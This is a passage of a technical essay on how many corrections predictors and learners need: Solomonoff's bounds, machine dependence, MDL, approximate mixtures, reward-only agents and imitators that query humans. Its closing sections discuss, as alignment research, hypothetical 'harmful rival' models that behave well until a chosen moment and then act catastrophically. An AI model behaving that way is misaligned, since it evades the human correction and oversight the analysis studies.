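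The mixture made 1,000 fewer errors than the bound allows because it gave the first 1 a probability of about 2^(−1000). This single error shrank the mixture's probability for the data by a factor of about 2^1000, but in the proof each error accounts for a factor of only 2. The bound is therefore loose whenever a few very surprising bits carry most of the information about the target.

Corrections to an AI system are labels for inputs that users supply. If the predicted sequence included those inputs, K would have to include the complexity of the users and their world. To avoid this, the predictor can mix over rules that assign each label a probability, given the input and everything that came before. The true rule still contributes its weight times the probability it gave the labels, whoever chose the inputs, so the bound depends only on the complexity of the labelling rule.

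### Random sources

When the source is partly random, nobody can predict every bit, so Solomonoff's 1978 theorem compares probabilities. Let y be the true probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far, and let z be the mixture's probability. If one adds up (y − z)² over all rounds, the expected total is at most

½ ln 2 · K(μ), or about 0.35 K(μ).

Hutter gives this constant, (ln 2)/2. Chernov and colleagues give ln 2, which is twice as large, because they add the squared gap for the symbol 0 to the squared gap for the symbol 1. With only two symbols, these gaps are equal in size, so the results agree. Under the coin-flip definition, both bounds gain an additive constant.

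The proof has four steps:

1. The true source is one of the terms in the mixture, so ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x) for every string x. Taking logarithms gives ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ K(μ) ln 2.
2. The relative entropy h = y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)) measures how far apart the two predictions are in one round. It is the average logarithm of the true probability of the next bit divided by the mixture's probability, and it is zero when y = z.
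3. Now add up h over the first n rounds. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and multiplying the conditional probabilities of successive bits gives the probability of the whole string. The expected total is therefore the expected value of ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)), where x is the string of the first n bits. By step 1 it is at most K(μ) ln 2, however large n is.
4. In every round, 2(y − z)² ≤ h. For example, if y = 0.9 and z = 0.5, the left side is 0.32 and the right side about 0.37. Halving the limit from step 3 gives the theorem.

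For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total is at most 347. A round with a gap of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of rounds in which the mixture is off by 0.1 or more is at most about 34,700. With probability 1, the gaps shrink towards zero.

### Errors beyond those of an informed predictor

A bound on the sum of squared gaps does not by itself bound the number of errors. In Hutter's example, an informed predictor, which knows the source, errs in round t with probability about 1/t², while the mixture errs with probability about 1/t. The squared gaps would have a finite sum, as Solomonoff's theorem requires. The informed predictor's expected number of errors would be finite, but the mixture's would be infinite, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

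Hutter proved that this cannot happen. Suppose both predictors always guess the bit they consider likelier, and let E be the informed predictor's expected number of errors in the first n rounds. The mixture's expected number of errors is then less than

E + H + √(4EH + H²),

where H is the total relative entropy from the proof above, at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. If E is zero, this comes to 2H, or about 1.39 K(μ), which is weaker than the direct bound of K. The formula is useful when there is noise.

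Suppose a labelling rule and its noise rate together have a complexity of 1,000 bits, and one label in ten is wrong at random. Leaving out the constant, the bounds are:

| Rounds | Expected errors of the informed predictor | Most additional errors the mixture can expect | Additional errors as a share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | about 17,400 | 1.7% |
| 100 million | 10 million | about 167,000 | 0.17% |

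The mixture makes little more than one error per wrong label here, but an adversary who chooses where the wrong labels go can force any deterministic learner to make two errors for each. Random noise at a steady rate is easier to handle because it becomes part of the source.

Noise does slow learning, though. In Hutter's example, a dealer throws one of two dice each round, following a fixed rule, and the player bets on the colour. One die has four black faces and two white, and the other has two black and four white. A bet costs $3 and a correct one returns $5. A player who knows the rule and always bets on the likelier colour is wrong a third of the time and earns 33 cents a round on average. Betting on each colour in proportion to its probability would instead be wrong four times in nine and lose 22 cents a round. A player who doesn't know the rule, but always bets on the colour the mixture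 makes likelier, is sure to have a positive expected profit after about 229 K rounds plus a constant, where K is the complexity of the source. For a 20-bit source that is about 4,600 rounds plus the constant. Hutter points out that this too is an upper bound, so the player may start to profit sooner.

Hutter also proves a lower bound for the version of the mixture that guesses at random. If the matching informed predictor's expected number of errors, E, is more than 2H, the mixture's is more than E + H − √(2EH). This does not prove that complex sources take many errors to learn. When E is more than 2H, the square root is also more than 2H, so the bound is less than E and implies no errors beyond those of the informed predictor. The bound also depends on H, which can be far smaller than K(μ) ln 2.

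### Future errors, given the data so far

K(μ) counts all the information in the source, including whatever the first few observations would reveal. Chernov and colleagues illustrate this with a sequence that repeats one picture for ever. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels with 24 bits of colour per pixel can have a complexity of about 6.3 million bits. Solomonoff's bound is then that large, even though any sensible predictor would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times.

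Their own bound starts from the data x that have already arrived. If x consists of l symbols, the expected sum of squared errors from then on is at most

(K(μ|x) + K(l)) ln 2

plus a constant. K(μ|x) is a conditional description length, the number of bits needed to specify the source to someone who already has x. After one picture, that number is close to zero and l is 1, so only the constant remains.

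The predictor makes fewer errors here because a whole picture counts as one symbol. If the picture arrived bit by bit and its bits were random, the predictor would get about half of the 6.3 million bits wrong before the first repetition. The number of errors therefore depends on how much information each piece of feedback provides.

Chernov and colleagues show that no bound of this form holds without the term K(l). Their example is a sequence of l zeros followed by ones. Just before the switch, K(μ|x) is close to zero, because a program given the l zeros can count them to find where the switch comes. But nothing in those zeros marks l as special, so the mixture still incurs a log loss of about K(l) bits at the switch. The term is usually small. For l up to a million, it is at most about 40 bits plus a constant.

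A second version of the bound replaces K(μ|x) with a conditional complexity that never increases as data accumulate, and replaces K(l) with a term that depends on how untypical the data are for the source. If the data are random with respect to the source, this bound does not grow with the length of the past data.

Similarly, a learner that had already read a lot of human writing would need few corrections if that writing contained most of the information about the target and the learner predicted as the mixture does.

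### A computable source and an uncomputable predictor

All these results assume that the source is computable. Any finite record of feedback meets this assumption, since a program can contain the record as a list. If the list is long, however, the bound is large.

One version of the result needs no assumption about how the data are generated. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) measures error by log loss, the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability that a predictor gave to the bit that occurred. On every finite sequence x, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any predictor in its pool by at most log₂(1/w), where w is that predictor's weight. This follows from ξ(x) ≥ w ν(x), where ξ(x) and ν(x) are the probabilities that the mixture and the predictor give to x. So even if no program generates the data, the mixture predicts them almost as well as any computable method.

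The mixture is not computable, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. For any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the sequence. The universal mixture does learn it, because the sequence is computable and therefore has a finite K, so the mixture cannot be computable.

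A program can still approximate the mixture's predictions. Sterkenburg explains that the approximations converge to the right probability, but that we can't tell how close they are at any point. Anyone who needs a prediction has to stop the approximation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, turns Putnam's argument into a statement about complexity. Here a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making errors on it, however late. Suppose the shortest program for a predictor is p bits long. A program that runs the predictor and reverses each prediction is only a constant number of bits longer, and it generates a sequence on which the predictor is always wrong. That sequence therefore has complexity at most p plus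 a constant. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity greater than n, so p must be at least n minus a constant.

Legg also shows that a predictor of about n bits suffices. It has a built-in number h, which is how many programs of at most n bits go on producing output forever. Each round, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have produced enough output, then predicts using one that agrees with the data. It needs h to determine when to stop waiting, because some programs never output the next bit. Writing h down takes about n bits, but no general method can compute it. The predictor is also far too slow to use, since for n = 100 it has to run about 2.5 × 10^30 programs.

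Legg's theorem applies to predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity. A single complex sequence may need only a simple predictor. For example, a predictor that always answers 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complex its beginning. But Legg also proves that for every n there is a single sequence, with a complexity of about n, that no predictor much shorter than n bits can learn. Some of the information needed to learn such a sequence must be in the predictor from the start, because observation alone will not supply it. This result is a lower bound on the predictor's length, not on its number of errors.

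### The choice of universal machine

The constant by which K can differ between universal machines may be large enough to give the bound almost any value.

Given an ordinary universal machine U and any target T, we can define a machine V that reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 0, V produces T. If it is 1, V runs the rest of the program on U. V is universal because it can run any program for U with one extra bit. On V, T has a complexity of one bit, so the bound is one error. The construction works for any T, including the intended behaviour of an AI system or a table of a billion random answers.

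A different machine can make the simplest target expensive. Let W have m special programs:

- 0 produces endless ones.
- 10 produces one zero and then endless ones.
- 110 produces two zeros and then endless ones, and the pattern continues up to m − 1 zeros.

If a program begins with m ones, W removes them and runs the rest on U. W is therefore universal too, but except for W's special outputs, the shortest program for any output is m bits longer on W than on U.

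Suppose the coin-flip mixture for W predicts an endless sequence of zeros. At the start, the program 0 has weight 1/2 and predicts a 1. All the programs that predict a 0 have slightly less than 1/2 between them, so the mixture predicts a 1 and is wrong. In the next round, the program 10 outweighs all the programs that predict a 0, and the mixture is wrong again. It makes m such errors in a row. If m is a trillion, a universal predictor actually makes a trillion consecutive errors on a sequence of zeros, so the problem is more than a loose upper bound.

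The theorem that K is nearly independent of the machine still holds, but it applies to two fixed machines and longer and longer sequences, so that the constant bounding the difference between the machines becomes small in comparison. Someone who wants to know how many corrections a given target will take instead fixes the target first and then compares machines. In that case, Sterkenburg writes, the difference between two machines "can be literally anything".

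Ruling out machines like W, which probably nobody would use, makes the choice of machine unimportant only for targets with long descriptions. Reasonable machines may nearly agree, because ordinary programming languages can interpret one another with fairly short programs. Suppose, for illustration, that an interpreter takes 10,000 bits in either direction. Switching languages then changes the bound by at most one per cent for a target with a million-bit description, but for a 500-bit target it could raise the bound to as much as 10,500.

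It also fails when we compare the simplicity of two rules. Changing the language can lengthen one description by 10,000 bits and shorten the other by as much, so it can reverse a difference of just under 20,000 bits. Two rules with million-bit descriptions can easily differ by less than that. The choice of language could then determine whether a simplicity bias favours the intended behaviour over a rival that fits the same feedback.

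Nobody has found a principle for identifying which machines are natural. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) discusses Müller's 2010 attempt to define a machine-independent version of Solomonoff's probabilities. Müller concluded that "There is no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence". Solomonoff long regarded this dependence as a serious flaw, but later accepted the choice of machine as a subjective way of putting prior information into the predictor.

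For AI systems, even reference machines that look natural may give very different values of K. One candidate is a bare programming language, and another is the same language with a pretrained language model built in. A program that imitates the second on the first may have to contain the whole model, which can take up to 16 billion bits for the billion-parameter network. That figure is only an upper bound on how much K can differ between the two. The actual difference for human values depends on how much of their description the model already contains.

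### Whether the bound justifies a preference for simplicity

Writers on Solomonoff's theory have often seen the theorem as a justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction of the argument, Solomonoff's predictors favour sequences that compress well, and they provably converge to the truth on essentially any source. It seems to follow that favouring simplicity leads to the truth.

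Sterkenburg rejects this using a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter. Each choice of universal machine gives a coin-flip predictor, and each choice of weights that a program can approximate from below gives a mixture over Levin's enlarged pool. By the theorem, these two sets of predictors are identical, so choosing a machine amounts to choosing a prior.

The proof of Solomonoff's bound works for any prior that gives the true source positive weight, even if the prior does not favor simpler sources. Hutter states that, for any countable class of sources and any positive weights, the total relative entropy is at most ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true source. According to Sterkenburg, the argument therefore shows only that a predictor that assumes a computable source does well when the source is computable.

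This objection is sound for long-run convergence, but the total number of errors depends on the weights, as machine W shows. A prior based on short programs keeps that number low for targets that are simple on the chosen machine, but Solomonoff's theorem gives no reason to expect the target to be simple on that machine. For an AI system, whether the target is simple in this sense depends on the intended behaviour and the system's actual biases.

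In a later paper, Sterkenburg defends Occam's razor on other grounds, deriving a justification from statistical learning theory without assuming that the truth is simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes that paper but describes the relevance of Occam's razor to decision-making as obscure.

The two main complaints about Solomonoff's theory are that its predictions depend on the choice of machine and that the mixture is uncomputable. Defenders reply that the predictions of different universal mixtures almost surely converge with enough data, and that one can use computable approximations. Sterkenburg reports Neth's argument that these two replies do not work together. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, and two approximations can fail on different ones. They may therefore go on disagreeing however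 much data they receive, even though the ideal mixtures they approximate would converge.

Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's, given a suitable machine and suitable limits on computation. So calling a neural network an approximate Solomonoff predictor implies nothing about how many mistakes it will make. To bound its mistakes, one has to find out which targets the network gives high weight, and whether its way of predicting keeps the bound logarithmic in the target's weight.

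## Learners whose mistakes grow with one over the prior weight

The bound of log₂(1/w) holds because each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. If a mistake can remove less than that, the learner may make up to about 1/w mistakes on the same target. For a 20-bit target (w = 2⁻²⁰), the limit rises from 20 to about a million. Few practical learners take a weighted vote over every hypothesis, so it matters which of them still remove at least half of the remaining weight with each mistake.

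### Following one hypothesis at a time

A single-hypothesis predictor follows only the surviving hypothesis with the greatest weight. If all the feedback labels are correct, each mistake eliminates that hypothesis and, in the worst case, no others. Every hypothesis the learner follows before the target must weigh at least w, the target's weight. Since the weights sum to at most 1, at most 1/w hypotheses can weigh at least w, and one of them is the target. The learner therefore makes at most 1/w − 1 mistakes, which is 1,048,575 for a 20-bit target.

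*Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) gives an example in which each mistake eliminates only one rival. The target predicts 1 in every round. Each rival predicts 1 before a certain round and 0 from that round on, and the round is different for each rival. All N hypotheses have weight 1/N. Suppose the learner breaks ties in favour of the rival that switches earliest. In round 1 it follows the first rival, predicts 0 and is wrong. In round 2 it follows the second rival, which fits the first bit but now predicts 0, and is wrong again. It makes N − 1 mistakes before only the target remains.

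A weighted vote with the same weights and the same feedback makes at most one mistake. In each round only one surviving rival predicts 0, and the others outvote it until only one rival and the target are left and their votes tie.

The example doesn't depend on ties, since giving each earlier rival slightly more weight would have the same effect. It needs a great many rivals that each have at least the target's weight and are wrong at different times. A prior that favours short descriptions makes this harder to arrange. "Endless 1s" has a very short program, while the program for "1s until round 734,201, then 0s" has to contain the number. More generally, the obvious way to describe a rule that differs from the target on a single input is to describe the target and add the exception, which takes more bits than describing the target alone.

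The choice of universal machine can still bring the problem back. On one such machine, every program that starts with 0 continues with a 20-bit number i and outputs i ones followed by endless zeros, except that the largest i gives endless ones. Every other program starts with 22 ones, followed by a program for an ordinary universal machine. The shortest program for endless ones then has 21 bits, and 1,048,575 other sequences have programs of the same length. If the true sequence is endless ones, a learner that predicts with the shortest program that fits, and breaks ties by taking the lowest i, makes one mistake for each of those other sequences.

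A simple rule with many exceptions is a more natural kind of complex target. A single-hypothesis learner may start with the rule alone and make one mistake per exception. But each exception also adds bits to the target's description, so the number of mistakes here grows roughly with K rather than 2^K.

### Minimum description length prediction

The best-known method of this kind is the minimum description length principle, or MDL. It picks the hypothesis that minimises log₂(1/w) + log₂(1/p), where w is the hypothesis's prior weight and p is the probability it gave the data. The first term is the length of the hypothesis's own description, and the second is the length of the data's description given the hypothesis. Minimising this sum is the same as maximising wp, so MDL chooses the MAP hypothesis. Because MDL uses probabilities, it also works for sources that are partly random.

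Poland and Hutter study two ways of predicting with it. A static predictor finds the best hypothesis for the data so far and uses its probabilities for the next symbol. A dynamic predictor adds each possible next symbol to the data in turn, finds the best hypothesis for each extended sequence, and compares the scores. The table gives their bounds on the expected squared gap between predicted and true probabilities, summed over all symbols and rounds, when the true source has weight w.

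| Predictor | Bound | For a 20-bit source |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | ln(1/w) | 13.9 |
| Dynamic MDL, rescaled so that its predictions sum to 1 | 1/w + ln(1/w) | 1.05 million |
| Dynamic MDL | 8/w | 8.4 million |
| Static MDL | 21/w | 22 million |
| Static MDL, rescaled | 32/w | 33.6 million |

The example with the run of 1s shows that a learner can make on the order of 1/w mistakes, though the constants in the bound may come partly from the method of proof.

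For the rescaled dynamic predictor, the term 1/w comes from the rescaling. The score of a string is the largest value of weight times probability that any hypothesis gives it. The scores of the possible continuations can add up to more than the score of the string itself, because a different hypothesis may be best for each. Rescaling removes this surplus, which lowers the probability of the symbol that actually comes. Added up over all strings, the surpluses come to at most 1, because most of the terms in the sum cancel. The effect on each prediction is the surplus divided by the string's score, which can be as small as w times the string's true probability, so the limit of 1 becomes 1/w.

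Even a set of coins can produce an error of this order. Suppose one coin is fair and N others land heads with probability 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on towards 1/2. All have equal prior weight, and the fair coin is the true one. Poland and Hutter report that the static predictor's total squared error for heads is at least (N − 4)/84. With 10,000 biased coins that is 119, while the mixture's total is at most 4.6. They regard this case as tolerable in practice because the error shrinks steadily over an enormous number of tosses. In the example with the run of 1s, the error stays large for about 1/w rounds. They also cite proofs that the error always shrinks steadily for independent draws from a fixed distribution, provided that the prior weights decrease fast enough.

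Predicting with one hypothesis at a time can also make a learner overconfident. Suppose the pool contains a fair coin and a coin that always lands tails, with equal weights, and the true coin is fair. If the first toss is tails, the always-tails hypothesis fits better, so the static predictor gives heads a probability of zero. Its expected log loss is therefore infinite, whereas the mixture loses at most one bit more than a predictor that uses the fair coin's probabilities.

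Poland and Hutter describe the usual way of building a neural network, with a complexity penalty to prevent overfitting, as a search for an MDL hypothesis. Christiano makes a similar comparison in the comments on Michael Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), and adds that efficient algorithms will probably run one hypothesis most of the time. So developers use the kind of learner for which the general guarantee is only 1/w.

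A sequence of 1/w mistakes is much less likely, because each correction would have to rule out one rival and leave all the others unaffected, while training a network on one example usually changes its behaviour on similar examples too. Randomness would also help. A learner that draws its hypothesis at random in proportion to weight keeps a mistake bound that grows only with log(1/w), provided the inputs don't depend on the draw. The number of mistakes a network makes therefore depends partly on whether its training is more like this random draw or more like a search for the single best hypothesis.

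### Predictors that are nearly ideal

A network can also act as a mixture predictor while its parameters stay fixed. Suppose developers train it on sequences from many sources, each supplying some share of the sequences. The predictor with the lowest average log loss on this data is the mixture of the sources weighted by their shares, so its total error on a source with share w is of order log(1/w).

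Real training stops short of the minimum. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much of the guarantee survives. Let η be the number of bits by which a predictor's expected total log loss, over a whole sequence from the mixture, exceeds the minimum. On a target of weight w, the predictor's total squared error is then at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The second term arises because the target seldom appears in training. If only a share w of the sequences comes from the target, an error that adds one bit of loss on those sequences adds only w bits to the average loss. A shortfall of η bits can therefore allow about η/w such errors.

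Li and Teng show that the term η/w is tight, by damaging an ideal mixture in a place where the average loss hardly registers it:

1. Take a target that generates one fixed sequence, and a string y with which that sequence begins. Let q be the mixture's probability that a sequence begins with y. It is at least w, because the target always begins that way.
2. Leave the mixture as it is, except after y. There, for the next N symbols along the target's sequence, predict 0 and 1 with probability 1/2 each.
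3. Each changed prediction costs at most one bit when it comes up, and on data from the mixture it comes up with probability at most q. The total cost is at most qN, so a shortfall of η leaves room for N = η/q changes, rounded down.
4. On the target itself, every changed prediction comes up. Each adds 1/2 to the total squared error, which is 1/4 for each of the two symbols.

The excess error is greatest when hardly any other source begins with y, so that q is close to w. Under the universal prior, Li and Teng find infinitely many targets with such a beginning. Each consists of m ones, a zero, m further bits that no program much shorter than m bits can produce, and then endless zeros. The mixture gives the part before the endless zeros a probability within a constant factor of 2^(−K), so the excess error is of order η·2^K.

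Suppose K = 30 and η = 0.001, and ignore the constant factors. Then N = 0.001 × 2^30, so for about 1.07 million rounds the predictor does no better than a coin toss on a target that an ideal mixture would learn with at most 30 mistakes. The extra squared error is about 537,000. If the damaged predictions lean very slightly towards the wrong symbol, which requires only a very slightly larger η, a learner that always guesses the likelier symbol makes about a million mistakes. To keep the second term of the bound as small as the first, η would have to be below 3 × 10^(−8) bits for the whole sequence.

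The theorem shows that some predictor with a tiny shortfall fails this badly. Nothing in particular would lead gradient descent to that predictor, whose only bad predictions are a million along one path. A milder version of the problem is likely, though, because errors in rare cases have so little effect on the average loss. Li and Teng cite earlier work on distillation, the training of one network to imitate another, in which average gains accompanied worse performance on underrepresented groups.

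The excess is much smaller on average when the target is drawn at random with the training weights. Li and Teng prove that the expected excess over the ideal mixture's squared error is then at most η ln 2, or about 0.0007 when η is 0.001. This is consistent with the failure above, because an excess of 537,000 on a target of weight 2^(−30) adds only 0.0005 to the average. The bound allows a predictor to fail this badly on only one target of that weight. A benchmark whose tasks are as varied as the training data, and in the same proportions, would almost certainly miss the failure. However, the people who correct an AI system do not draw the intended behaviour at random from its training data, so the average-case result does not directly apply to that behaviour.

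### Giving a rare target more training weight

Li and Teng also cover the cases between the average and the worst. Suppose the network meets targets in use with different frequencies from those in training, but no target is more than C times as common as it was. The average squared error then exceeds that of the ideal mixture for the new frequencies by at most

ln 2 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

With η = 0.001, the bound varies enormously:

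| Targets in use | C | Bound on average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Same frequencies as in training | 1 | 0.0007 |
| A family of targets with a combined training weight of 2^(−10) | 1,024 | 12 |
| One target with a training weight of 2^(−30) | 2^30 | about 750,000 |
| The same target after developers raise its training weight to 1% | 100 | 5.8 |

In the second row, the bound depends on the prior weight of the whole family. An individual member may have extremely little weight, but the bound then limits only the average over the family.

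The last row shows how much targeted training can help. If developers devote a fraction λ of the training data to a target or family, its bound is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare it was before. They need sequences that show the right behaviour, and the network must come within η of the minimum on the new data too. They can keep the old data, and if it makes up 99 per cent of the total with its composition unchanged, the bound on its average excess is only 0.016. With an even split, both bounds are about 0.76.

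Correcting a model by further training has a similar effect, since the corrected cases become a larger part of its data. The term η/w is therefore most worrying for a network with fixed parameters that must learn a rare target from its context, and less worrying for one that developers keep retraining on that target.

The choice of universal machine also matters more when the predictor is approximate. If two machines' description lengths differ by at most c bits, Li and Teng's bound on the average excess of a predictor with a shortfall of η contains the term 4^c η, whereas the penalty for an exact mixture is only of order c. With η = 0.001, the term is about 1,000 for c = 10 and about a billion for c = 20. With an interpreter of 10,000 bits, the bound would be too large to be useful.

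Two changes to the training objective would weaken the dependence on 1/w. If the developers can sort the training data into categories, they can minimise the excess loss in the worst category instead of the average excess loss. If the excess in category j is η_j bits, the average excess squared error there is at most η_j ln 2, however small the category. They could also train on the square of each sequence's log loss, which penalises large failures more heavily. The bound then contains √(η/w) in place of η/w, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. In the example with K = 30, a shortfall of 0.001 on this new measure would make the square-root term about 1,000 instead of a million, before constant factors.

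With a finite training set, η may be infinite, because a network can give zero probability to something absent from that set. Li and Teng show that their results still hold if one measures the shortfall by squared error instead, but the constants then depend on the sources and on the length of the sequences.

### Learners that choose actions

An agent that acts may receive only a reward as feedback, and a reward can carry very little information. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), considers environments in which only one of N outputs earns a reward. Each failed attempt rules out a single output, so for any fixed strategy there is an environment in which the first N − 1 attempts fail. Specifying the right output takes about K = log₂ N bits, so the number of errors is about 2^K. No choice of prior or voting rule can avoid this.

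This is the worst case most likely to matter in practice. A network that is told only whether a long answer was exactly right would face this problem, unless it already gave the right answer a reasonable probability. Hutter suggests that earlier information can lower the bound. Once an agent has observed enough to reduce the conditional description length of its environment to 10 bits, a bound of order 2^K on its later errors falls to the order of a thousand.

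Hutter also considers a setting where the feedback carries more information. The agent predicts the next bit of a computable sequence and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if not. The reward reveals the true bit, so the agent learns as much from each round as Solomonoff's predictor does. Yet Hutter could again prove only a bound of about 2^K errors, where K is the complexity of the sequence.

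The halving argument fails here because it requires the probabilities of the two possible bits to sum to 1, as they do for Solomonoff's predictor. Hutter's agent estimates the probability of a reward for each output, and these two estimates need not sum to 1, because its mixture includes environments that withhold the reward whatever the agent does. For example, the agent may give output 0 a two per cent chance of a reward and output 1 a one per cent chance, and so choose 0. If no reward follows, it has learned little, because the hypotheses it can discard had only two per cent of the weight.

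A weaker argument still limits the agent to about 2^K errors. The true environment has a weight of about 2^(−K) and always rewards the right output. When the agent errs, it has chosen an output that looked at least as promising as the right one, so each error removes at least about 2^(−K) from a total weight that started at 1.

Hutter found no sequence that forced more than a number of errors proportional to K, and had a "strong feeling" that a bound of that order exists. The 2^K bound in this setting therefore reflects the limits of the proof, whereas in the search for one right output the number of errors really can grow as 2^K. A designer who knows that exactly one of the two bits earns a reward can also restrict the mixture to environments where this holds. The two estimates then sum to 1, and the halving argument applies again.

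### An imitator that asks for help

A learner can avoid some mistakes by asking a person what to do, but the number of questions may then grow with 1/w. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, design an imitator that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. The demonstrator may behave partly at random, and the environment never resets, so the imitator can't practise and start again. Its hypotheses are models of the demonstrator, each of which gives every action a probability. In each step it does the following:

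1. It ranks the models by their current weights and keeps a leading group. A model belongs to the group if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number that the designer sets.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any model in the group gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

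Suppose the group has two models. One gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The imitator does A with probability 0.5, does B with probability 0.2, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the models agreed completely, it would never ask. Only the demonstrator's own choices change the weights.

Let θ be the probability of asking in a given step. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

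|A| × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight of the correct model. A finite sum of cubes still allows infinitely many questions, but they must become rarer. The bound seems to depend on w only through 24/w, but α has to be small as well. The correct model stays in the leading group for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α must be well below w for the guarantee to mean much. If α is a fixed fraction of w, the bound grows with 1/w⁴. For a 20-bit model, two actions and α = w/100, it is about 6 × 10^31.

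Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and do not know whether a better bound is possible. Their imitator relies on a few leading models instead of the full mixture, so they compare it with MAP prediction, where errors can grow with 1/w.

In Cohen and colleagues' toy experiment, the imitator did far better than the bound guarantees. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and passes on the restaurant preferences of three clients as four yes-or-no features. For each client and feature, the probability of a yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3^12 = 531,441 possible models. A client quits once the recommendations make some other set of preferences more than 100 times as likely as the client's own. They ran the imitator 20 times for 32,768 steps each, with α = 10^(−14). On average, it queried the demonstrator about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

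Clients asked for a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator needed help with about four per cent of requests. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem would limit the sum of θ³ to about 2 × 10^50. The actual sum averaged at most about 487, since θ³ never exceeds θ.

Even so, 487 is far more than the 19 bits needed to specify one of the models. The demonstrator's choices were partly random, which made each one less informative, and the imitator was very cautious. With α = 10^(−14), it kept considering a model until that model was about 46 bits behind. After 1,000 steps of one run, for example, the leading models' probabilities for one recommendation ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

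The experiment doesn't test the worst case, because every choice by the demonstrator counts against many models at once. Choosing one restaurant without a Michelin star for a client rules out every model in which that client always insists on a star, and those models make up a third of the original pool.

Cohen and colleagues use a similar idea to argue that pretraining can help. The imitator can first watch the demonstrator for a while, and the resulting weights then serve as the prior in the theorem. If half of the weight confidently predicts one action and half another, a single observation nearly doubles the weight of the correct model. If α is proportional to w, each doubling divides the bound by about 16. Fifteen such observations would raise a weight of 2^(−20) to about 2^(−5) and shrink the bound by a factor of about 2^60. The argument fails if nearly all the rivals agree with the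 correct model at any given time and each departs from it at a different time, because watching then removes them only one at a time.

The guarantee also requires the correct model to be in the pool. To choose α, the designer must estimate w, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for doing so.

### Whether rivals fall together

Christiano describes a case in which any sufficiently cautious learner must ask about 1/w questions. The learner has N equally weighted hypotheses about what a person would do, one of them correct, and faces N decisions. On one decision, which the learner can't identify, all the bad hypotheses favor the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single bad hypothesis implies that the right action would be catastrophic, and the rest get it right. On every decision, then, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others, and the learner can't tell a false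 alarm from the one true warning. To be safe it has to ask all N times, and N is 1/w because the hypotheses have equal weight.

A majority vote would make only one mistake in this case, but that mistake would be the catastrophe. The logarithmic bound on mistakes still holds. The number of questions rises to about 1/w because we require the learner to make no mistakes at all.

In reply, Cohen accepts the example but considers it unrealistic. If the first observation is a paragraph of text, it will probably rule out at least half of the hypotheses ranked above the true one, because they predicted something else. As long as later observations do the same, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of one over the true hypothesis's prior weight.

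Christiano agrees that this will hold for a while, but the hypotheses that remain afterwards are competent and err very rarely. The result then depends on how much weight they have compared with the correct hypothesis. If models take a trillion bits to describe, Christiano would not be surprised if the intended one needed 100 bits more than a harmful rival, and an overhead proportional to 2^100 would be unworkable. Cohen expects the difference to favour the intended model, because a rival that behaves well until a chosen moment has to compute the right behaviour and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano objects that a program can be simpler than one of its parts, for example when it finds that part by running something else. Cohen also points out that one question is enough to refute a single rival, however much weight it has, so a large ratio is harmful only if the weight is spread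 over many rivals that err at different times.

Vanessa Kosoy formalizes the disagreement in the *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* discussion. She assumes that the correct hypothesis has weight at least δ, that harmful hypotheses have total weight at most ε, and that everyone's behaviour is deterministic. The learner drops every hypothesis with weight below δ. It then acts without asking only if the remaining hypotheses all give the same answer or if one answer outweighs the other by more than ε, so that the harmful hypotheses cannot have determined the result.

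Each question removes about half of the total weight until that weight approaches ε, after about log₂(1/ε) questions. Each later question removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, so at most about ε/δ more questions are needed. With ε = 2^(−20) and δ = 2^(−30), the total is roughly 20 + 1,000 questions, whereas 1/δ is about a billion. Christiano accepts the result for deterministic behaviour but expects ε/δ to be squared if people act partly at random.

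A trained network probably goes through the first stage, because early corrections concern common situations in which many wrong rules fail together. The second stage could be short or impractically long, depending on how many of the remaining rules agree with the intended behaviour on nearly everything people check, and on whether each needs its own correction.

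## Whether trained neural networks favour short descriptions

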